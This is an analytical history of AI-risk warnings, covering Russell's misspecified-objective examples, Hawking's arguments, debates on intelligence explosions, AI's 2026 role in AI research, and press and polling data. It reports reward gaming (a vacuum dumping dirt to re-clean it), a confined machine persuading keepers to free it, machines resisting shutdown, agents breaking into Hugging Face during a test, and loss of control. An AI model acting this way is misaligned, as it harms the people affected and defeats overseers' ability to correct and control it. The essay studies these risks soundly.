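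| 90 | 10 | 94.9 | 31.6 | 126.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 109.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The best division is worth about 141, and the machine's choice is worth only 100. Most of the damage comes from the last units of water the machine takes. When it takes the town's final unit, its score rises by 0.5 and the town loses 10.

The table also shows why Russell worried more about capable machines than about weak ones. A machine that can divert only 75 units leaves a joint value of 136.6, which is close to the best. If engineers improve it until it can divert all 100, its score rises and the joint value falls to 100.

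Including the town in the objective is not enough if the designers get its importance wrong. If they give the town's water a tenth of its true weight, the machine leaves the town about one unit. A firm rule that reserves at least 40 units for the town works much better. The machine then takes 60, and the joint value is 140.7. But the designers can only write such a rule if they have thought of the town, and a machine that acts in the real world affects far more things than anyone can list.

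The result is extreme because cooling and the town compete for the same water, and because the machine's objective always favors more cooling. If the station needed only 60 units and the machine gained nothing by supplying more, it would have no reason to take the other 40. Giving machines limited goals like this is one way to reduce the danger. Russell wrote only that machines would "often" go to extremes.

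Norvig (2015), Russell's co-author, raised a more general objection in *Ask Not Can Machines Think*. He accepted that a machine with the wrong description of what people want will produce the wrong results, but answered that people make this mistake when designing every kind of system, not just AI. The framers of the US Constitution, he wrote, made an error of specification when they allowed slavery, and correcting it led to more than 600,000 deaths. He also cited stock markets that let speculators create bubbles.

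The example of slavery is hardly reassuring, since it shows how much harm a bad specification can do even when everyone involved is human. Norvig also did not discuss a way in which people differ from machines. A human water manager knows that a town needs water, whether or not it is in the job description. Russell made a similar point in his own Edge essay of January 2015, which MIRI included in its collection. He wrote that AI researchers treat the utility function as coming from outside the system, so they blame bad results on the function and not the system. People cannot avoid blame in this way, because others expect them to learn what is desirable as well as how to achieve it.

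Russell proposed changing the aim of AI research from building intelligence alone to building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He compared this to nuclear fusion research, where containing the reaction is part of the job and not a separate ethical concern. He added that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research.

### Hawking's answers of 2015 and his last book

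In his BBC interview of December 2014, Hawking still spoke of humans being unable to compete with machines. Ten months later he gave a clearer account in written answers to Reddit readers, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

A teacher of AI told Stephen Hawking that every class led to what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation", after the films about killer robots. The teacher thought that software has no motives and only optimises a function that people wrote, so the real danger is unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the warnings. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He argued that a superintelligent machine would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own.

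He explained this with an anthill. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The harm to the ants is a side effect of a sensible plan, like the dry town in the water example.

Hawking's anthill analogy shows how indifference can kill, but it does not show that people would ever be as helpless as ants. His argument for that depended on an intelligence explosion. He told another reader that once machines became better than people at designing AI, they might improve themselves until their intelligence exceeded ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails". Unlike the ants, who had no say in what the engineer wanted, people can influence a machine's goals, and Hawking advised doing so before the machine exists.

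He wrote that researchers did not agree on how long human-level AI would take, and that readers should distrust anyone who was certain that it would or would not arrive in their lifetimes. His advice did not depend on any particular forecast. He wanted the work to start at once, and not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on", because learning to make AI beneficial might take decades.

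A biologist objected that Hawking seemed to treat AI as a new species competing for resources. The biologist wrote that living things compete because natural selection has shaped them to, and that a machine might have no interest in reproducing. In reply, Hawking gave up the part of Warwick's argument that relied on biology. He agreed that people should not assume machines have the goals of evolved creatures, and said that a designed machine could in principle have any goals. But he warned that it would try to survive and gather resources as a step towards whatever goal it had.

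His answers covered unemployment as well as superintelligence. He said that machines could give everyone a life of luxurious leisure if people shared the wealth, or leave most people miserably poor if the machines' owners lobbied successfully against sharing it. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome. That danger comes from human politics and would exist even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

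Hawking died in March 2018, and *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out that October. Its chapter on AI added little to the argument, and much of it repeated the joint article of 2014 and the Reddit answers, including the anthill and the snails. Hawking also wrote, less carefully, that AI might develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours. The word "will" suggests a machine that starts to want things by itself, an idea he had rejected on Reddit. In his better account, the conflict arises because people gave the machine a goal without foreseeing what it would do to achieve it.

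### Whether an intelligence explosion is likely

A misspecified objective can do harm without an intelligence explosion. The machine in the water example could be a simple controller that does arithmetic well. But an explosion would make the problem much harder, because people would have little time to notice a bad objective and might be unable to correct it.

Norvig objected that no amount of intelligence can solve some problems. He had recently spent an hour reading the news from the Middle East and thinking about it, and had not found a solution. He wrote that a machine that thought like a person but a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

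Norvig's argument works well against the idea that a superintelligence could do anything. It works less well against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which only requires machines to become better than people at designing AI. A problem that neither machines nor people can solve gives people no advantage. The Middle East example is also weaker than it sounds, because a thousand hours is about six weeks of continuous thought, and diplomats have spent far longer than that.

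In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) argued that an explosion would need a system that could repeatedly carry out four steps: experimenting, finding simplifying structures, designing new computing methods, and giving its products autonomy and resources. He rejected the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which gathering enough AI in one place would set off an explosion.

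He thought experiments by machines were already feasible, since a few automated scientists existed. Pure reasoning would not be enough, because outside mathematics and parts of physics, knowledge grows almost entirely by testing ideas against the world. This seriously limits the speed of any intelligence explosion, since even a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can't make cells grow a thousand times faster.

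Researchers need simplifying structures because, for most interesting problems of reasoning, the computation required by every known general method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra element doubles the computation, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more elements, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Faster machines therefore help little unless researchers keep finding such structures. Dietterich did not base his argument on the structures running out, because few computer scientists would say that their research had reached its limits.

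Researchers had also shown several times that programs could design algorithms. Dietterich considered regulating such research but thought the rules would be hard to enforce. He preferred to limit the autonomy and resources given to new systems. He wrote that engineers limit the resources of new devices every day, and he saw a devious machine that persuades people to lift those limits as more a matter for science fiction. Vinge had argued the opposite, that a confined machine that thought much faster than its keepers could get them to free it.

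### AI's share of AI research in 2026

In 2015 Dietterich wrote that almost no AI systems were designing new computing devices or algorithms, and that most recent advances reproduced human knowledge without extending it. Neither statement is still true in 2026. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, because it has published figures on its own research.

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures. Both overstate Claude's part in the research, since a person may decide what the code is for. Anthropic therefore also tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude's choice held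 up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Those choices matter because daily research is largely a chain of them, as The Next Web pointed out. If Claude keeps getting better at making them, the difference between an AI assistant and an AI researcher will shrink quickly.

The speed of research has changed less than Claude's share of the code might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Writing code and choosing experiments are only parts of research, and people still have to wait for computers to run the experiments. A speedup of less than double is a long way from an explosion in Good's sense, in which each generation of machines would bring the next one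 sooner with little help from people.

It may not stay there. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tracked the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone. That length used to double about every seven months, or slightly more than triple each year. By mid-2026 it was doubling about every four months, which is roughly an eightfold increase each year.

AI systems now do much of the first three of Dietterich's four steps, at least where a computer can run the experiment. People still decide how much autonomy and computing power the resulting systems get. Dietterich's belief that such limits are easy to enforce looks less plausible since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

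Anthropic has described a future in which AI improves itself without human help and only the supply of computing power limits the pace. According to The Decoder, the company warned that rare cases of misalignment might become more frequent and less understood "until we lose control of them". It also said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. In 2014 the same concern came mainly from physicists, philosophers and a few computer scientists.

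### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico at the start of 2015 and circulated a draft letter there. Tegmark wanted a text that could be signed both by people who feared superintelligence and by researchers who thought the press had treated their field unfairly. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the resulting letter on 11 January.

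The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long and very mild. The signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and might help to end disease and poverty. They recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Their strongest word for the risks was "pitfalls". They did not mention superintelligence, human extinction or loss of control, and they did not ask anyone to stop or slow down.

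More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by the first day, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre. *AI Magazine* later printed the letter with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, and the number eventually passed 11,000. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Rees, Bostrom, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and many of the best-known researchers in machine learning, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

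Norvig and Dietterich also signed the letter, in the same month that they criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion. Their signatures show how little someone had to believe to sign it. The letter is good evidence that leading researchers wanted more work on safety, but not that they shared Hawking's fears.

### The research agenda and the grants

A longer document came with the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, later published it as an article. Much of it concerns ordinary problems such as unemployment, privacy and legal liability for self-driving cars. For the safety of AI systems themselves, they divided the work into four parts:

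- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not also do something unwanted.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

Misspecified objectives are a problem of validity. A proof about a system shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. The system can still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers wanted a clean floor but instructed it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

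They admitted that nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. This is a problem for Russell's hope of machines provably aligned with human values. A proof can show that a machine follows its specification, but someone still has to judge whether the specification describes what people want.

One way around the difficulty is inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell had helped to develop, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour instead of being given an objective written by hand. In the water example, it might observe that people keep the town supplied even when the power station could use more, and infer that the town matters. But people often act against their own interests, so the machine might learn the wrong lesson.

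For the longer term, the agenda included research on systems that might interfere with their own reward signals and on machines that do not resist being switched off. The authors were cautious about superintelligence and quoted a panel of the main American association for AI research, which in 2008–09 had found "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more work on unexpected behaviour. They argued that a modest investment was justified if the chance of building very capable AI was more than negligible, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They "vigorously" rejected the suggestion that their agenda was "anti-AI".

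Musk also responded to the letter by pledging $10 million, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, contributed $1,186,000. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that on 1 July 2015 the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. They were to share about $7 million over up to three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each. The grants were small compared with the billions of dollars a year that Russell had written the world was spending on making AI more capable.

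Three of the projects tried to get machines to learn what people prefer by observing how they behave. Others dealt with AI systems that explain their decisions, human control of weapons, and the effects of AI on the economy. Dietterich received a grant to study how a system could detect situations its designers never anticipated and then act cautiously. A £1 million grant for policy and technical research went to the Oxford and Cambridge centres, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). Most of this was ordinary academic work that a researcher could do without expecting machines to threaten humanity.

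Newspapers and websites made the letter and the grants sound more dramatic. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research* presented the letter as an attempt "to combat the dangers of the technology", though the letter does not contain the word "danger". Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects* (2015) said that the projects would "stop an AI taking over the world". Business Insider's *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding* said the projects were meant to ensure that AI "doesn't turn out evil". In the institute's announcement of the grants, Tegmark had said that the trouble with the Terminator scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues, not that it would happen.

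## How the press reported the warnings and what the public thought

Most people learned of these warnings from short news stories. Press coverage of Hawking's is the easiest to check, because readers can compare the fullest versions of what he said in two interviews, in 2001 and 2014, with the stories based on them.

### Hawking's answer to *Focus* in 2001

*Focus* asked Hawking which was more likely to succeed humanity: robots with superior AI or a genetically engineered "super race" of people. In the English text he later supplied to Angelica, he said genetic engineering could improve the human race, but only slowly, because people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change. Computers, he said, double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger" that they would develop intelligence and take over. He called it urgent to develop direct connections between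 computers and the brain, so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

Hawking's figures had computers doubling in power every 18 months, which meant they would be about 4,000 (2¹²) times as powerful by the time the first genetically engineered children turned 18. By these figures, genetic engineering was a poor way to keep up with machines.

The Associated Press gave readers nearly the opposite impression. According to its report *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), Hawking said that humans who hope to compete with AI will have to improve themselves through genetic engineering. Three newspapers reported his remarks the same way: *The Observer*, in Paton Walsh's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001); *The Independent*, in Carrell's *Hawking: it's time for GM people* (2001); and the *New Zealand Herald*, in an article by Jeremy Rees.

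| Version | Main remedy | Computers double every | Links between brain and computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking's own text | Brain links | 18 months | The one thing he called urgent |
| AP | Genetic engineering | 18 months | Quoted near the end |
| Paton Walsh | Genetic engineering | Month | Quoted in the fourth paragraph |
| Carrell | Genetic engineering | 18 months | One sentence, as an alternative |
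| Rees | Genetic engineering | 18 months | Quoted after the passage on genes |

All four stories mentioned the brain links, which Hawking thought urgent, but none opened with them. Someone who read only the headline and the first paragraph would have missed them and learned about the remedy he thought slow.

Paton Walsh mistakenly wrote that computers double their performance "every month", whereas Hawking had said every 18 months. At the monthly rate, a computer would be about 262,000 times as fast after 18 months, rather than twice as fast.

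Angelica blamed the confusion on translation from English into German and back. That explains some odd wording, but all four stories also quote Hawking as saying that people should take the genetic road if they want biological systems to stay superior to electronic ones. Nothing like this appears in the text he supplied. Translation does not usually add a sentence, so the magazine's editors may have rewritten his answer or taken the line from another part of the interview. If so, the reporters copied the German version fairly faithfully, and their main fault was not asking Hawking what he had said.

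Genetic engineering was also the bigger news story in 2001. *The Observer* filed its article under a special report on the ethics of genetics, and the *Herald* added links to its coverage of New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification. Sue Mayer of Genewatch, a policy research group, told Paton Walsh that it was naive to think genetic engineering would help people stay ahead of computers. Hawking's figures support her point, so she was criticizing him for a view he probably did not hold.

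### The BBC interview of 2014

In December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking about new software that helped him to speak. Intel had developed the system, with a program from the British company SwiftKey that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. Hawking said that primitive forms of AI like this had already proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that a machine would redesign itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

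The BBC gave nearly as much space to Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, who was more hopeful. He thought researchers were still a long way from having the computing power or the algorithms for full AI. He said nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help them without limit, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them, but he was betting on a good outcome. He disagreed with Hawking about how likely the danger was.

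Other parts of the BBC report were less dramatic. Hawking discussed terrorists' use of the internet, quoting the director of GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency. He also said he had kept his robotic voice because it had become his trademark and because he had heard that children who needed a computer voice wanted one like his.

AP's *Hawking: Artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) reduced the BBC's report to four sentences. AP kept the remark that primitive AI had been useful and the point about machines redesigning themselves, but left out Carpenter and the question about speech software. Omitting Carpenter matters more, because AP's readers, unlike the BBC's, could not see that people who knew about AI disagreed.

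After that, the press mostly quoted Hawking's sentence without its context. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) did so, although it also mentioned that many AI developers disagreed. In May 2023, five years after Hawking's death, the *New York Post* ran the warning as a news story. The fact-checking site Snopes (2023) correctly confirmed that he had said it, but this did not address the missing context.

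Snopes also quoted a 2017 speech in Lisbon in which Hawking said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation unless people learned to prepare for the risks and avoid them. This conditional warning is closer to his written answers of 2015, but journalists remembered the shorter, blunter sentence from the BBC.

### Films in the news

The journalist Rees opened his 2001 story with a "Terminator-style future" and then described the films, in which machines set out to annihilate people. The comparison was his own, as Hawking had not mentioned any film or said that computers would attack anyone.

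Scientists and pollsters, like journalists, drew on films. Hawking and his co-authors linked their 2014 article to one. YouGov, a polling company, illustrated its 2023 article on public fear of AI with a picture credited to Tri-Star Pictures, the studio that released *Terminator 2*. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation on how British newspapers covered AI as a threat to human existence, Horváthová (2025) observed that news stories often refer to the fiction that was once the only place for such ideas. She cited research suggesting that most people have little experience of real robots and so base their ideas of them on films.

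The dissertation also cites two studies of newspapers. One found that 248 British headlines about AI in the first five months of 2023, or 37% of those examined, were about some impending danger, the most common theme. The other found that leading American newspapers treated AI mainly as a business story between 2009 and 2018. Because the studies cover different countries, they cannot prove a change over time, but they suggest that frightening headlines about AI were not yet the norm when Hawking spoke to the BBC.

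The Terminator illustrates Russell's and Hawking's later warnings poorly, because its machines are hostile and the warnings did not depend on hostility. A reader who knew of them only through the film could easily think that showing machines to be incapable of hatred would refute the warnings.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft examined every article that the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million in all. Horvitz had co-chaired the 2008–09 panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

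A program first picked out the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 of them. Fast and Horvitz then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 15 cents to read each paragraph. Three workers read every one. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, both on five-point scales, and ticked any of a list of hopes and concerns that they found in it. One concern was "loss of control", which the researchers explained with two films, giving "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples. (Skynet is the computer network in the Terminator films.)

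From these ratings they calculated three things for each year:

- the share of all articles that discussed AI;
- the number of AI articles that were optimistic or pessimistic on average;
- the share of AI articles with at least one paragraph expressing a given hope or concern.

The workers agreed well on whether a paragraph was about AI (97%) and less well on whether its mood was optimistic or pessimistic (70%). For the hopes and concerns, Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three workers must tick a box before it counted. They tested this on military uses of AI. When they required two ticks, every paragraph they counted was correct, but they missed 41% of the relevant ones. When they required one tick, they missed none, but about a fifth of the paragraphs they counted were wrong. They chose one tick. However, they checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked, so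 the test could not find relevant paragraphs that all three workers had missed.

Coverage of AI shrank after 1987, during an "AI winter" in which the industry failed to deliver what it had promised and investors lost interest. Coverage was lowest in 1995, between Vinge's symposium paper and Warwick's book, and began to rise steeply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz did not know why, but they pointed to new successes with neural networks and to a front-page story about the meeting of Horvitz's own panel. The rise began about five years before Hawking spoke to the BBC, so his warnings did not start it.

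Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. Hopes for AI in medicine and education became more common, as did fears about jobs. The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control grew to more than three times its 1980s level. A 2009 article reported this fear among computer scientists before Hawking had returned to the subject. Worries about the ethics of AI also became more common. On this subject, Fast and Horvitz quoted a 2015 article that named Musk and Hawking among those who feared machines that make decisions but have no morality.

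The *Times* could stay mostly optimistic while the fear of losing control grew, because that fear remained a rare topic even after its share tripled. The workers found only 231 mentions of it in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact size of the increase, because the numbers are small and perhaps one label in five is wrong.

### Newspaper coverage and public opinion

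Fast and Horvitz used the *Times* as a stand-in for public opinion because no other collection of text went back so far. It is a weak stand-in because editors decide what to print, and a business reporter writing about a promising new company produces an optimistic article whether or not readers share the optimism. An article can also mention a fear in order to dismiss it. The *Times* is also only one newspaper, and its readers are not typical Americans.

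The researchers tried to check their result on Reddit. They trained a program on the labelled paragraphs to recognise fear of losing control, ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that contained the words "artificial intelligence", and found a similar rise. But Reddit's users are not typical either, and many of them were discussing the news.

Polls show that public opinion can differ widely from press coverage. In 1987 the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm to society. According to the Monmouth University Poll, 39% said more harm and 20% said more good. In that period, the *Times* published more optimistic articles about AI than pessimistic ones. When Monmouth repeated the question in 2015, 42% expected more harm and only 11% more good. Fast and Horvitz wrote that recent polls, like their own study, found more optimism than pessimism, but the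 Monmouth poll found the opposite.

### Polls from 2015 to 2019

Monmouth interviewed 1,005 American adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015, four months after the BBC interview. It asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, while 55% were not too worried or not at all worried. Worry was more common among people with no education beyond high school (54%) than among college graduates (28%).

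These opinions were tentative, since many respondents were judging something the interviewer had just described to them. Three in ten had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments.

Business Insider reported in March 2016 that 36% of people in Britain thought AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity, based on a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 people for the British Science Association. In the same year, YouGov asked Britons to name up to three things most likely to cause human extinction, and just 5% chose robots or AI, according to its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). The two results are compatible, since someone may agree that AI is a threat and still rank nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic above it.

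American polls from these years are just as sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list compiled by a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the following examples:

- Morning Consult (2017, 2,200 people) asked whether AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, and 50% agreed while 31% disagreed.
- Gallup and Northeastern University (2017, 3,297 people) found that 76% expected AI to change life and work fundamentally within ten years, and that 77% of those expected the change to be good.
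- The Brookings Institution (2018, 1,535 people) found that 32% thought AI was a threat to humans and 24% thought it was not.

Morning Consult's result is the least believable. People tend to agree with survey statements, and the respondents did not have to compare AI with any other threat.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute produced the most careful survey of the period, which YouGov conducted in 2018. The results appeared in January 2019. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported that YouGov questioned 2,387 Americans and matched them to a sample of 2,000 with the same mix of age, sex, race, education, religion and politics as the country. After reading a short explanation, 41% supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it.

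Zhang and Dafoe then asked about something close to general AI. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* gives their definition as machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". Support fell to 31%, and opposition rose to 27%. They next asked people to suppose that somebody could one day develop such machines, and to say how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

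| Expected effect on humanity | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| Neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

More people expected harm (34%) than benefit (26%). AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had thought a good result more likely than a bad one, giving an extremely good result a 27% chance on average and an extremely bad one 9%. That 9% can't be compared directly with the 12% of the public who chose "extremely bad", because it is an average probability rather than a share of people. An expert who gave extinction a one-in-ten chance would not have chosen "extremely bad" as the expected outcome.

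The public also expected these machines much sooner than the experts did. The typical respondent gave a 54% chance of having them by 2028, while the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance by 2061, though for a stricter definition. As of December 2026, the public's estimate looks much more accurate. That doesn't mean the public understood the technology better, since people may have thought AI was more advanced in 2018 than it was.

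Zhang and Dafoe also tested the idea, which they attributed to Pinker and others, that mainly men worry about advanced AI. They found that women supported developing it less than men did.

### The polls of 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys show much more worry, though the results still depend heavily on wording. In Britain, YouGov questioned 1,287 adults online on 4 December 2025 and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29% of them very concerned. The Office for National Statistics asked a milder question in June 2026 and found that 38% of adults in Great Britain thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought the opposite, and 43% thought the two were equal (ONS, 2026).

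In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% of 1,128 Americans surveyed in August 2025 chose robots or AI as one of the three likeliest causes of human extinction, far fewer than chose nuclear war (55%). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters from the following summer, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

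Several pollsters went back to the subject in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone:

- Public First questioned 2,064 Americans for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.
- The same firm asked people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at 55% to 65%, depending on the country.
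- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews, also found more worry about people using AI to do harm, although most Americans worried about both. On this point the public is closer to Lanier, whose example was killer drones, than to Hawking.

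Worry about extinction does not rank high among people's everyday concerns either. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps they doubted that anyone could do much about the danger, or thought it too far off to affect their vote. A person can also tell a pollster that extinction is likely without believing it in the way they believe ordinary facts about their life, such as when the rent is due.

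### Whether the warnings changed opinion

To see a change, a pollster has to ask the same question more than once. Our World in Data pointed out that long-run, comparable data on AI is rare and that most surveys cover only a single moment. These are the most useful series:

| Question | Country | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good to society (Cambridge Reports, then Monmouth) | US | 39% (1987), 42% (2015), 41% (2023) |
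| Worried about a threat to the existence of the human race (Monmouth) | US | 44% (2015), 55% (2023) |
| AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov) | Britain | 5% (2016), 7% (2022), 17% (2023) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | US | 46% (April 2023), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | US | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

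Only the first series begins before the warnings. Between 1987 and 2015, Warwick, Joy and Hawking all made headlines, and the share of Americans who expected more harm than good rose by three points, which is within the margin of error. The share who expected more good fell from 20% to 11%, but most of those people seem to have moved to the middle answer. Computers also changed a great deal in those 28 years, so even that shift may have had nothing to do with the scientists' warnings.

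In Monmouth's 2015 poll, people who had heard more about AI were no more worried about it. The share who were worried was 44% among people who had heard a lot, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing. This suggests that the warnings had not frightened people but does not prove it, because college graduates had heard the most and were also the least anxious. Education could have hidden an effect of the news.

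The British series covers the years when Hawking's last book and Russell's *Human Compatible* came out. Fear of extinction by AI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but the share of Britons who wanted the government to plan for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% to 44%. The warnings may have contributed to this rise, or the pandemic may have made people more supportive of government planning in general.

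Public concern rose sharply later. In January 2023, the Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated its earlier question to 805 Americans, and 55% were worried that AI could threaten human existence. The chatbot ChatGPT had been available for two months, and 60% of them had heard of it or something like it. The best-known warnings of 2023 had not yet appeared. In Britain, the number of people who named AI as a likely cause of human extinction then more than doubled in 15 months. In reporting this increase, YouGov mentioned both the new programs and a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

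Two polls in the AI Impacts list give a rough measure of that statement's effect. The research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 Americans in April 2023 how much they worried about the negative effects of AI, and asked a similar number in June, a few days after the statement came out. The share who worried at least a fair amount rose from 29% to 32%. That is a very small effect for a warning that many of the field's leading researchers had signed, though the question was about harm in general, not extinction.

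Quinnipiac's figures for 2026 look similar. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen by 11 points in the year to March. After the September warnings, it was two points lower than in March. Quinnipiac has no earlier result for its question about human survival, so nobody can say whether the 73% was a response to the news.

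Concern can also fall while warnings continue. When YouGov asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", 46% were concerned. The figure was 37% two years later and 43% by the end of June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). After that, concern rose mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that it had gone from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups could read the same scientists, so their different reactions suggest that people judge a warning partly by what their political side thinks of AI and the companies that make it.

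A better test would be to question the same people before and after a warning, or to show the warning to only half of a sample. None of these pollsters did either for the warnings of 1993 to 2019. Their figures fit the explanation that people became more afraid once they could use capable AI themselves, but the figures cannot rule out that years of headlines had prepared people to see it as dangerous.

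## Who counted as an expert

Most people who read that machines might destroy humanity could not check the claim, so they had to decide whether to trust whoever made it. Some critics said they should not. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on an economics blog, a former Microsoft employee wrote that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had all raised the possibility of a "killer AI", but that none of them, to the writer's knowledge, had worked substantially with AI.

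One objection is that fame in physics, engineering or business does not make someone an expert on AI, so warnings from famous outsiders deserve little weight. Hawking and Rees were outsiders in this sense, since they spoke publicly about AI without having worked in AI research.

### Trusting a person and judging an argument

People use this objection as a reason to distrust someone's word and to ignore their argument, but it justifies only the distrust.

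Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, but he offered little to support the claim. His decades of work on black holes had not taught him how engineers build learning machines, so listeners were right to discount his warning and give it only about as much weight as any well-read scientist's opinion.

A year later, Hawking gave an argument on Reddit about misspecified objectives. Anyone can test it on the example of the power station and the town, and the result does not depend on who presents it, so ignoring the argument because Hawking was a physicist does not show that it is wrong.

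In practice, it is hard to judge an argument separately from the expertise of the person making it, because the argument may contain a premise that only specialists can assess. Hawking thought people would be helpless because he expected an intelligence explosion. Readers who could not tell whether an intelligence explosion was plausible had to rely on someone else's judgment, and an AI researcher's seems more reliable on that question than a physicist's.

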